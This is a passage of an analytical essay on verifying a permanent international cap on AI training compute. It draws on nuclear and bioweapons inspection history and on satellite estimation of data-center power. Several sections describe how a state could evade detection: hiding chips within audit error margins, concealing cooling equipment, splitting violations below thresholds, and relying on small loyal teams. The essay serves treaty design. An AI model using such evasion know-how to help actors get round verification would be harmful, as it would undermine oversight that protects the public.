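# Verifying that no actor secretly exceeds a permanent ceiling on AI capability

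## What a ceiling on AI capability is and what checking it requires

A ceiling on AI capability is a maximum that states agree no government, company or alliance may ever exceed. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban developing any AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Several research groups have since written longer versions, some of which are meant to be temporary. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose holding AI back until someone knows how to safely build systems much smarter than humans, which they think could take decades.

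Under a permanent ceiling, every party permanently gives up the possible gains of going higher, and does so because the others do. If one party suspects that a rival is secretly exceeding the ceiling, it has a strong reason to exceed it too, whether or not the suspicion is right. The agreement therefore depends on each party's confidence that the others are complying.

### Why proposals count computation

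Most written ceilings limit compute, the computing power that developers use to produce or improve a model (training) or to run the finished model (inference). The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Inference is more naturally measured as a speed, in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip.

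An H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, so sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week takes about 1,600 chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips nearly four months.

Capability is much harder to write into a treaty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the science of testing models is young, so a verifier with secure access to the right model might still fail to establish what it can do. A model is also a file, so an actor can copy it or keep it on a disk that inspectors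 never see.

Chips are physical objects, and the largest AI projects need thousands of them in buildings with large power supplies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also points out that compute can be counted, that one party can deny it to another, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Other inputs would be less useful to track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little space that inspectors would have to search everywhere for them.

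Training compute is still a loose proxy for capability. Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, a fixed limit permits more capability every year. The limit's effect also depends on how compute is counted. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes the original training in the total for a fine-tuned model, one that a developer has adapted with further training. For a distilled model, a smaller one that learns from a larger model's output, it also counts the larger model's training. Without the distillation rule, an actor could present a small model with a modest FLOP count that had inherited much of its ability from a far larger one.

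### Where the line would go

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four specify a number. The four are the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human*, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 policy plan by Miotti and others.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring from | Ban on computing speed above |
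|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

Proposed training limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the lower limits are much harder to verify. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP takes an industrial site running for months. Several companies have already exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used roughly four and five times that much training compute. The chips for such a run would fit in a facility well under 10,000 H100-equivalents, around the size below which data centers start to blend in with ordinary buildings. Their proposal therefore also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together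 outside a monitored facility.

A ceiling could also be a share, for example that no actor may hold more than 20% of the world's AI compute. This is harder to check because the verifier must know the world total as well as the actor's own holdings. Drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Suppose an actor declares 3 million chips (and treat all chips as equal, though they aren't). Its share is 15% if the 4.5 million untraced chips all belong to others, but 22% if 1.5 million of them are secretly its own, and its declaration is the same either way. An actor's allies can also help it appear to comply with a share cap by overstating their own holdings, and an actor that buys nothing can breach the cap if others scrap old chips.

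### Completeness and correctness

Verification normally starts with declarations. The party under inspection, which Baker and colleagues call the prover, reports its chips and what it does with them, and the verifier tests the report. The report is incomplete if it leaves something out, such as a data center in a mountain, and incorrect if a declared facility does something other than what the prover declared. Confirming every line of the report does not show that it is complete.

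Baker and colleagues, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material, divide the work into four subgoals:

- Declared work really happened as declared. A training run that the prover reports as a small language model was that model.
- The declared work is within the rules, since a prover may honestly report a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices.
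- Declared data centers do no undeclared work on the side.
- No undeclared data centers exist, and no large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

They class the third subgoal with completeness because the declaration omits the secret job. For an inspector, though, the subgoal is more like correctness, because it concerns a building the inspector can already enter.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation is possible. If the verifier is unsure of one, confidence in the others doesn't make up for it, because a sensible cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If a regime would catch 95% of violations under each of the first three subgoals and 40% under the fourth, its detection rate against a well-informed cheat is about 40%. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which an actor combines several violations that are each too small to matter alone,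 such as using some spare hours in declared facilities and some undeclared chips. They propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall limit, for instance at half.

### Six layers of verification

The verifier would want more than one method for each subgoal. Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers, grouping similar ones together, and each layer could in principle cover all four subgoals by itself.

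One layer of verification is built into the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software can make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. This layer monitors the computation more directly than any other. But the evidence of cheating would have to come from the cheater's own chips, and individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken security features of this kind.

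Two further layers of verification monitor the chips from outside. Network taps on the data cables between chips copy a random sample of the traffic, which the verifier compares with the traffic the declared job should produce. Analog sensors record things like power draw, which the verifier uses to estimate how much computing the chips did. Trusted computers then rerun random pieces of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, and any computing that the declared work doesn't account for must be explained. A diversion smaller than the estimates' margin of error could go undetected.

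The remaining layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the other parties' intelligence services, all of which depend on people. They rely on large groups being bad at keeping secrets, and AI projects have been large. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, respectively. A covert project could use fewer people, choose them carefully and watch them closely, and it will need even fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering.

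The list omits satellite images because Baker and colleagues consider them a supplement that can help identify sites to inspect but cannot complete a subgoal.

Whistleblower programs and interviews could start almost at once, but the chip-based and device-based layers will probably remain open to circumvention until engineers solve a long list of problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data center that all sides have checked. They are much less hopeful about verification for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

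### Missed violations and false alarms

The case for stacking layers is that several mediocre methods can combine into a good one. If three layers each miss 30% of violations and fail independently, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

The first figure depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that one violation in ten is of a kind that defeats all three layers, and that each layer still misses 30% overall. Each layer must then miss about 22% of the remaining violations, and the combined miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11%, four times the first figure. If the layers always fail together, the second and third add nothing and the combined miss rate is 30%.

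The real layers share weaknesses. A small, loyal and closely watched team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human spying all at once. Locks that stop a chip from running forbidden work offer only partial backup against hidden data centers, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, because someone must first find the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips, by other means. But an attempt to defeat one layer can also be caught by another, because tampering with chips or sensors takes people, and those people may talk.

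Small miss rates matter more when a ceiling is permanent. If actors make 25 separate attempts to exceed it while it is in force, and each has a 2.7% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is about 50%.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three layers wrongly flags an honest actor in 5% of years, and one flag is enough to raise an alarm, an honest actor faces a false alarm in about 14% of years. With nineteen honest actors and one cheat, the verifier can expect two or three false alarms a year besides the real one, so an alarm is right about a quarter of the time. If the verifier waits until two layers agree, an honest actor's chance of a false alarm in a given year falls below 1% and an alarm is right about 85% of the time, but the share of violations that escape rises from 2.7% to 22%. Better instruments reduce both false alarms and missed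 violations, but with a given set of instruments the verifier can reduce one only by increasing the other.

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then escalating through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Escalating gradually makes false alarms less harmful, but it also gives an actor who is cheating more time.

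### Three inspections or seven

Verification therefore yields a probability, and someone has to decide what probability is enough. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept. Governments faced this decision in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to inspect the sites of a set number of suspicious events each year. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy recalled that the United States had first insisted on between twelve and twenty visits, then reduced this to between eight and ten. By March it was asking for seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and treated anything more as spying.

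In his *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), the British prime minister Harold Macmillan estimated the chance of catching a secret test in Russia. Assuming about twenty-five unidentified events there a year, he put it at nearly one in four with seven inspections, one in five with five, and one in nine with three. He added that a series of tests would be easier to catch, and a simple sampling calculation supports this. If four of the twenty-five events were tests, and inspectors recognized every test site they visited, seven inspections would find at least one of the four 76% of the time, and three inspections 42%.

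But nobody had a firm count of suspicious events. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records that the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, spoke of about sixty a year at a White House meeting on February 18. He may have been counting weaker tremors than Macmillan was. Seven inspections would cover about 12% of sixty events, the same share that three would cover on Macmillan's count, so the technical uncertainty was as large as the gap between the two governments.

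McNamara still thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a high enough probability to rule out a significant test. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. He thought the Soviets could spread a series of tests over several locations, escape detection and learn something of military value. Macmillan remarked to Kennedy that whenever laymen raised the technical side, the experts told them that the problem was political. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, also reads the dispute as political, with three and seven as judgments about how much doubt each government should accept. In his reply, the *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* (1963), Kennedy treated the quota as negotiable and was willing to spread it over several years or let inspectors borrow visits from one year for another.

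The bargaining failed. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

Macmillan was willing to accept a low chance of detection because he thought the Soviets would lose so much if caught. That reasoning is weaker for AI if a large enough lead is lasting and decisive, which Daley considers possible. An actor that expects to gain such a lead might accept a one-in-four risk of exposure, and perhaps a much larger one.

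## How inspectors found or missed secret weapons programmes

In 1963 Macmillan and McNamara guessed at the odds for an inspection system that did not yet exist. Governments have since built inspection systems for nuclear material, missiles, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and a handful of states have tried to cheat them. Most of the big discoveries of cheating began with a defector, a foreign intelligence service or a war, and inspectors then confirmed them.

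### Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising never to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its research center at Tuwaitha twice a year, but the facilities inspectors visited took up not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Chief inspector Demetrius Perricos, quoted by the Washington Institute, said that most of the secret development work went on in another part of the site, which no safeguards inspector had ever entered. The inspectors were following their rules, which required them to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared.

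Iraq began secretly enriching uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, which foreign experts had dismissed. A calutron fires uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so a collector can catch it separately. The United States had found calutrons slow in the 1940s, so most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. The materials and electronics for calutrons were sold openly. Iraq ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe in a crude form, to specifications that would not raise suspicion, and finished them at home. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimates that the program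 employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium with calutrons came to light through the Gulf War of 1991, and partly by luck. An American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at a large building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. The ceasefire terms gave UN and IAEA teams access to any site in the country. The first team, in May, found stripped buildings, but noticed that Tarmiya's power supply was far too big for the transformer factory Iraq said it was. During that visit, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge calutron project. Soon afterward, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be the calutrons' magnets.

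Inspectors followed the discs to a military camp on June 23. Iraqi officials kept them out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On June 28 they arrived at another camp without warning, which Davis and Kay believe no on-site inspectors had done before. The guards refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove around the camp and, under fire, photographed what the trucks were carrying. Nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment programs, along with nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Eight of a planned seventy calutrons were running at Tarmiya, and Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb.

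The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to accept on top of ordinary safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes it as added legal authority to detect the kind of activity that Iran was then concealing. A state that accepts it must also report places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. If the state says it cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors some other way.

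### The Soviet biological weapons program

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and, around 1973, set up Biopreparat, an organization of nominally civilian vaccine and biotechnology institutes. Many of its scientists worked on weapons using plague, smallpox and anthrax. Some of the civilian work was real, and it needed the same fermenters, freeze-dryers and microbiologists as the weapons work.

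A major early clue to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions within a year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson settled the matter by mapping where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

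Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American experts knew from his account what to look for when they toured four institutes in January 1991, but their hosts still denied making weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed. Tens of thousands of people had worked in it over nearly two decades.

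This case is closer to forbidden AI research than the nuclear ones are. A laboratory training a forbidden model uses the same kinds of machines and staff as one training a permitted model, so a visitor who doesn't know what to look for sees an ordinary laboratory.

### Iran, and what remains after access ends

Iran hid two enrichment plants from the IAEA. Evidence of a secret centrifuge programme began to surface in 1995, according to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), but it was an Iranian opposition group that revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. The other plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew.

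The IAEA had more success finding traces of old work. It took samples at three suspected sites, at least partly on tips from governments, and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. In May 2025, MyJoyOnline reported, it concluded that three of four undeclared locations had belonged to a structured secret program that ran until the early 2000s, about twenty years earlier.

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors could no longer monitor its centrifuge workshops. On June 12, 2025, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from the country. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile,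 which included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency aims to notice within one month if a single bomb's worth of such material goes missing.

Inspectors regained some access in Iran for a while, and by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but none of the bombed ones. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA could not tell from the images what the activity was for. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and since then inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power plant.

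In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an outside group, places the plant inside the tunnel complex in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material. So the inspectors can say what Iran probably had on June 13, 2025, which known sites the bombs damaged, and what is happening at Bushehr. A register of AI chips would go out of date in the same way if inspectors lost access, because trucks can move chips too.

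### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and continued to make the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. From July 1988, up to thirty American inspectors lived next to the factory and watched its gate day and night. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop for inspection. The Americans could have a few missile canisters opened each year, and they later installed an X-ray machine to scan the others. They did not enter the production halls. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

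No evidence has emerged that a banned missile ever left through the Votkinsk gate. The one serious accusation of cheating under the INF Treaty concerned a cruise missile that Russia developed elsewhere. The United States made the accusation in 2014, years after it says flight tests began, and relied mostly on national technical means (its own satellites and other sensors). The resident inspectors had stopped work under the treaty in 2001. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, left out resident monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

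A guard at the gate of a chip factory could count the chips that leave in much the same way. At a data center, this method would work for chips but not for a forbidden AI model, which someone could carry out on a disk or send through a cable.

### What a clean record is worth

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the verification systems for three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, US–Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. The strongest system in wide use for each kind has had no known major failure. For bans on acquiring weapons, that system is IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol; for missile and warhead limits, the inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties; and for test bans, a network of about 300 stations that detect vibrations and airborne traces from nuclear tests. Their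 weaker predecessors did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built nuclear facilities under the older IAEA safeguards without the agency noticing, although no state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT.

The pattern is encouraging, but the strong systems have rarely been tested. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under each, and calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. Even a system that catches only half of all attempts would have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three.

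Even this calculation is too generous, because an attempt enters the record only if somebody finds out about it. If undetected violations stay secret forever, a system that catches one attempt in ten has the same perfect record as one that catches them all. The sensor network is an exception because it detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and North Korea announced each one, so a miss would have been obvious.

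Baker acknowledges the problem and gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, so governments tend to reveal their success. New governments also expose what earlier ones hid. I expect the first reason to be much weaker for AI, since an actor could gain a great deal by secretly using a forbidden system for research, espionage or military planning. The Soviet biological programme also stayed secret long after it had succeeded. A change of government may come decades too late.

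The IAEA is slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Baker notes that for 2021, the agency was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with the Additional Protocol in force.

### How much could stay hidden

According to the National Academies, a state can hide nuclear material it already has much more easily than it can hide the production of new material. A building the size of a house can hold hundreds of warheads, and a few people can look after it. The warheads' radiation is easy to shield and detectable only within about 100 meters.

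An inspector can still audit the production records and compare the total with what the state declares. The National Academies thought that even an exhaustive audit would leave a margin of error of at least 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium. For Russia, that margin was enough material for about 2,000 bombs. However, a state could confidently hide only around a fifth of the margin of error. If a state has 100 tons of material and the inspector's estimate is accurate to within 2 tons either way, the state has a 94% chance of passing the audit when it hides 0.4 tons, but only about a 50% chance when it hides the full 2 tons.

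On that basis the National Academies judged that Russia and the United States could each conceal material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could conceal enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two at most. These figures cover the audit alone, and a spy or defector might still expose the hidden material. South Africa is close to the best case for an audit. It dismantled its six bombs, opened its records and let the IAEA interview its staff, but the audit still left an uncertainty of just under 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, about enough for one bomb.

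The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for chips. If an actor owns 5 million H100-equivalents and the verifier knows the total to within 2%, the actor can confidently hide about 20,000. Those could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, but would need about a year and a half for 10^27.

New production is harder to hide. Making enough plutonium for ten bombs a year requires a reactor that gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect that. Making enough enriched uranium for ten bombs requires around 10,000 centrifuges, but these fit in 10,000 square meters and use about 300 kilowatts, like many large commercial buildings. The National Academies nevertheless thought it very unlikely that a complete secret production program could stay hidden over time in a country that declared its facilities and accepted inspection.

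They were confident partly because, they wrote, US intelligence had noticed every known foreign nuclear weapons program well before it produced a bomb. American planes photographed Israel's Dimona site under construction in the late 1950s, and a Soviet satellite found South Africa's test site in 1977. But the known cases, like Baker's record, leave out any program that was never discovered, and Iraq fits the claim poorly. Intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they missed its main enrichment method, and before the bombing they took Tarmiya for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory.

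### The inspection nobody has requested

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site that the state has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the strongest versions. Any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member has requested one, although the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention.

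A state that requests an inspection bears most of the risk. It has to justify the request, which may reveal a spy or an intercepted channel. The accused state can negotiate over access for several days after the team lands and may cover sensitive equipment, so a guilty state has some time to clean up, as Iraq did at the first camp. If the team finds nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused state can claim that inspectors have cleared it. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Governments can ask questions privately or impose sanctions instead, and every year that nobody requests an inspection makes the first request a more dramatic step.

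The IAEA had the power to call special inspections before 1991, but Davis and Kay found no record of any NPT member asking for one in Iraq. When the agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty, as Zak describes.

The National Academies were more optimistic. They expected the world to treat refusal of a well-founded request as an admission of guilt, and thought that commercial satellite images could replace secret evidence. Iran has since kept inspectors out of its bombed sites, arguing that the attacks made normal inspection impossible. The IAEA's board did not report Iran to the UN Security Council until September 2026 (Murphy, 2026), and Western governments were still pressing for access in November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). An AI agreement could avoid part of the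 problem by giving each side a yearly quota of visits to undeclared sites, some chosen at random, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation. Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to agree on a similar arrangement.

### Which clues exist for AI

Computation has no real counterpart to the radiation and residue that nuclear work leaves. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, release krypton-85, and an IAEA study cited by the National Academies found that a sampler could detect this gas more than 100 km downwind. Even a clean centrifuge plant leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. The heat and power use of computation, by contrast, stop when the chips stop, and an operator can erase the records.

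AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion, which outsiders can detect from its seismic waves. A developer can test a forbidden model inside the building where it trained the model. Outsiders might notice the results if the developer used the model openly, but a careful developer would hide such use.

How conspicuous a secret AI training site would be depends on where the ceiling is. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. The 100,000 chips that could train a 10^27 FLOP model in four months would need about 140 megawatts. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, so the site would be conspicuous in the same way as a plutonium reactor. The 1,600 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week would need only about 2 megawatts. They would use more power than a small centrifuge plant but would still fit in an ordinary industrial building.

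Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium because they are scarce, hard to make and necessary for developing advanced AI. Baker argues that with enough preparation, including secure ways to inspect chips, verifying large-scale AI development would be no harder than tasks states have already managed in nuclear arms control. But millions of chips are already in use, so a cheat could hold some back instead of building a secret factory. The National Academies found that retained stock is harder to detect than secret production. Unlike a stored warhead, though, hidden chips must draw power to be useful.

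Of the ways secret weapons programs have been exposed, disclosure by insiders applies best to AI. South Africa's weapons program employed about 1,000 people in total but never more than 300 at once, which is close to the 287 contributors named in the GPT-4 paper. The National Academies thought that any complete secret nuclear program would need at least several hundred people, and that one leak could expose it. But insiders can come forward late. The Iraqi engineer did so only after a war, and Pasechnik about sixteen years after Biopreparat began.

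## A single large data center hidden from view

Suppose a state secretly builds a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the total, including the other server parts and the network switches, would be about 150 MW, or perhaps 200 MW with denser hardware. Most methods of finding such a site rely on detecting the equipment that brings in the electricity and removes the heat.

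### Construction

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so satellites have many chances to photograph the work. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters across, show cleared land and new buildings. In sharper commercial images, an analyst can follow the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and finally the cooling and electrical equipment. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of computer racks will stand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

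The FAS report checks company announcements against such images. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a large data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from April 3 showed that builders had not yet finished the foundations, and the steel structures were still not quite complete in August.

But Khazna had publicly announced the project. FAS thinks optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's researchers have found data centers when they had a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A state hiding a data center would not disclose the county, and could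 choose a new design.

### Power and cooling equipment

A site that draws 150 MW from the grid needs a substation. In the United States this is usually an open gray slab with transformers and cables on it, but in China a plain rectangular building often covers it. Most data centers also have rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails. An operator can stay out of the utilities' meter records by generating its own power, but then it needs turbines, which are easy to count from above. In Memphis, local permits allowed xAI to install 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35.

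Cooling equipment is more informative, because an operator has to install enough of it to remove the heat the chips produce. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most sites put cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Some are air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans. Others are cooling towers, which evaporate water and have a few fans several meters wide.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a data center's power from a photograph of these cooling units. They used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They multiply this by the number of units, then divide by an overhead factor, because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, which is the power the computers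 can use. Multiplying it by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power of the whole facility.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good check on the model's cooling estimates. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates from these that they provide 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to about 212 MW.

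Most estimates are less exact. Based on the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. When it could compare its estimates with another figure, such as the power needed by a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so the model is probably less accurate than this comparison suggests. Epoch AI also calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site that uses 150 MW, that range is about 107 to 210 MW.

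Errors can be much larger when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some sites have no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a state trying to hide a data center might use it anyway.

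### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows what outsiders can measure in a country that publishes little. The Huawei campus, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in one zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye conclude that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 MW of IT power.

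The researchers then looked for signs of which buildings were running. In some images the cooling fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when fans are turning. Water vapor hung over at least one cooling tower, and cars were parked in front of another building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of operation at the first building to June 2025 and counts three buildings in operation by August 2026. Because satellite images can't show whether racks are in use, it assumes that about 76% of them are, which is the reported rate for the district. This lowers the estimate for the three buildings to 170 MW.

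To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000. If a treaty limited each actor to 100,000 H100-equivalents, this estimate could not show whether Huawei was complying, even if Horinger were its only site.

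Horinger is also an easy case because Huawei was not hiding it. Work began after an official ceremony, Huawei's own documents describe the servers, and the local government announced that it had accepted one of the buildings as complete. The study therefore shows how well outsiders can measure a site they already know about. Moving the cooling equipment out of sight could make an AI building there look like its neighbors.

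### Heat, data traffic and staff

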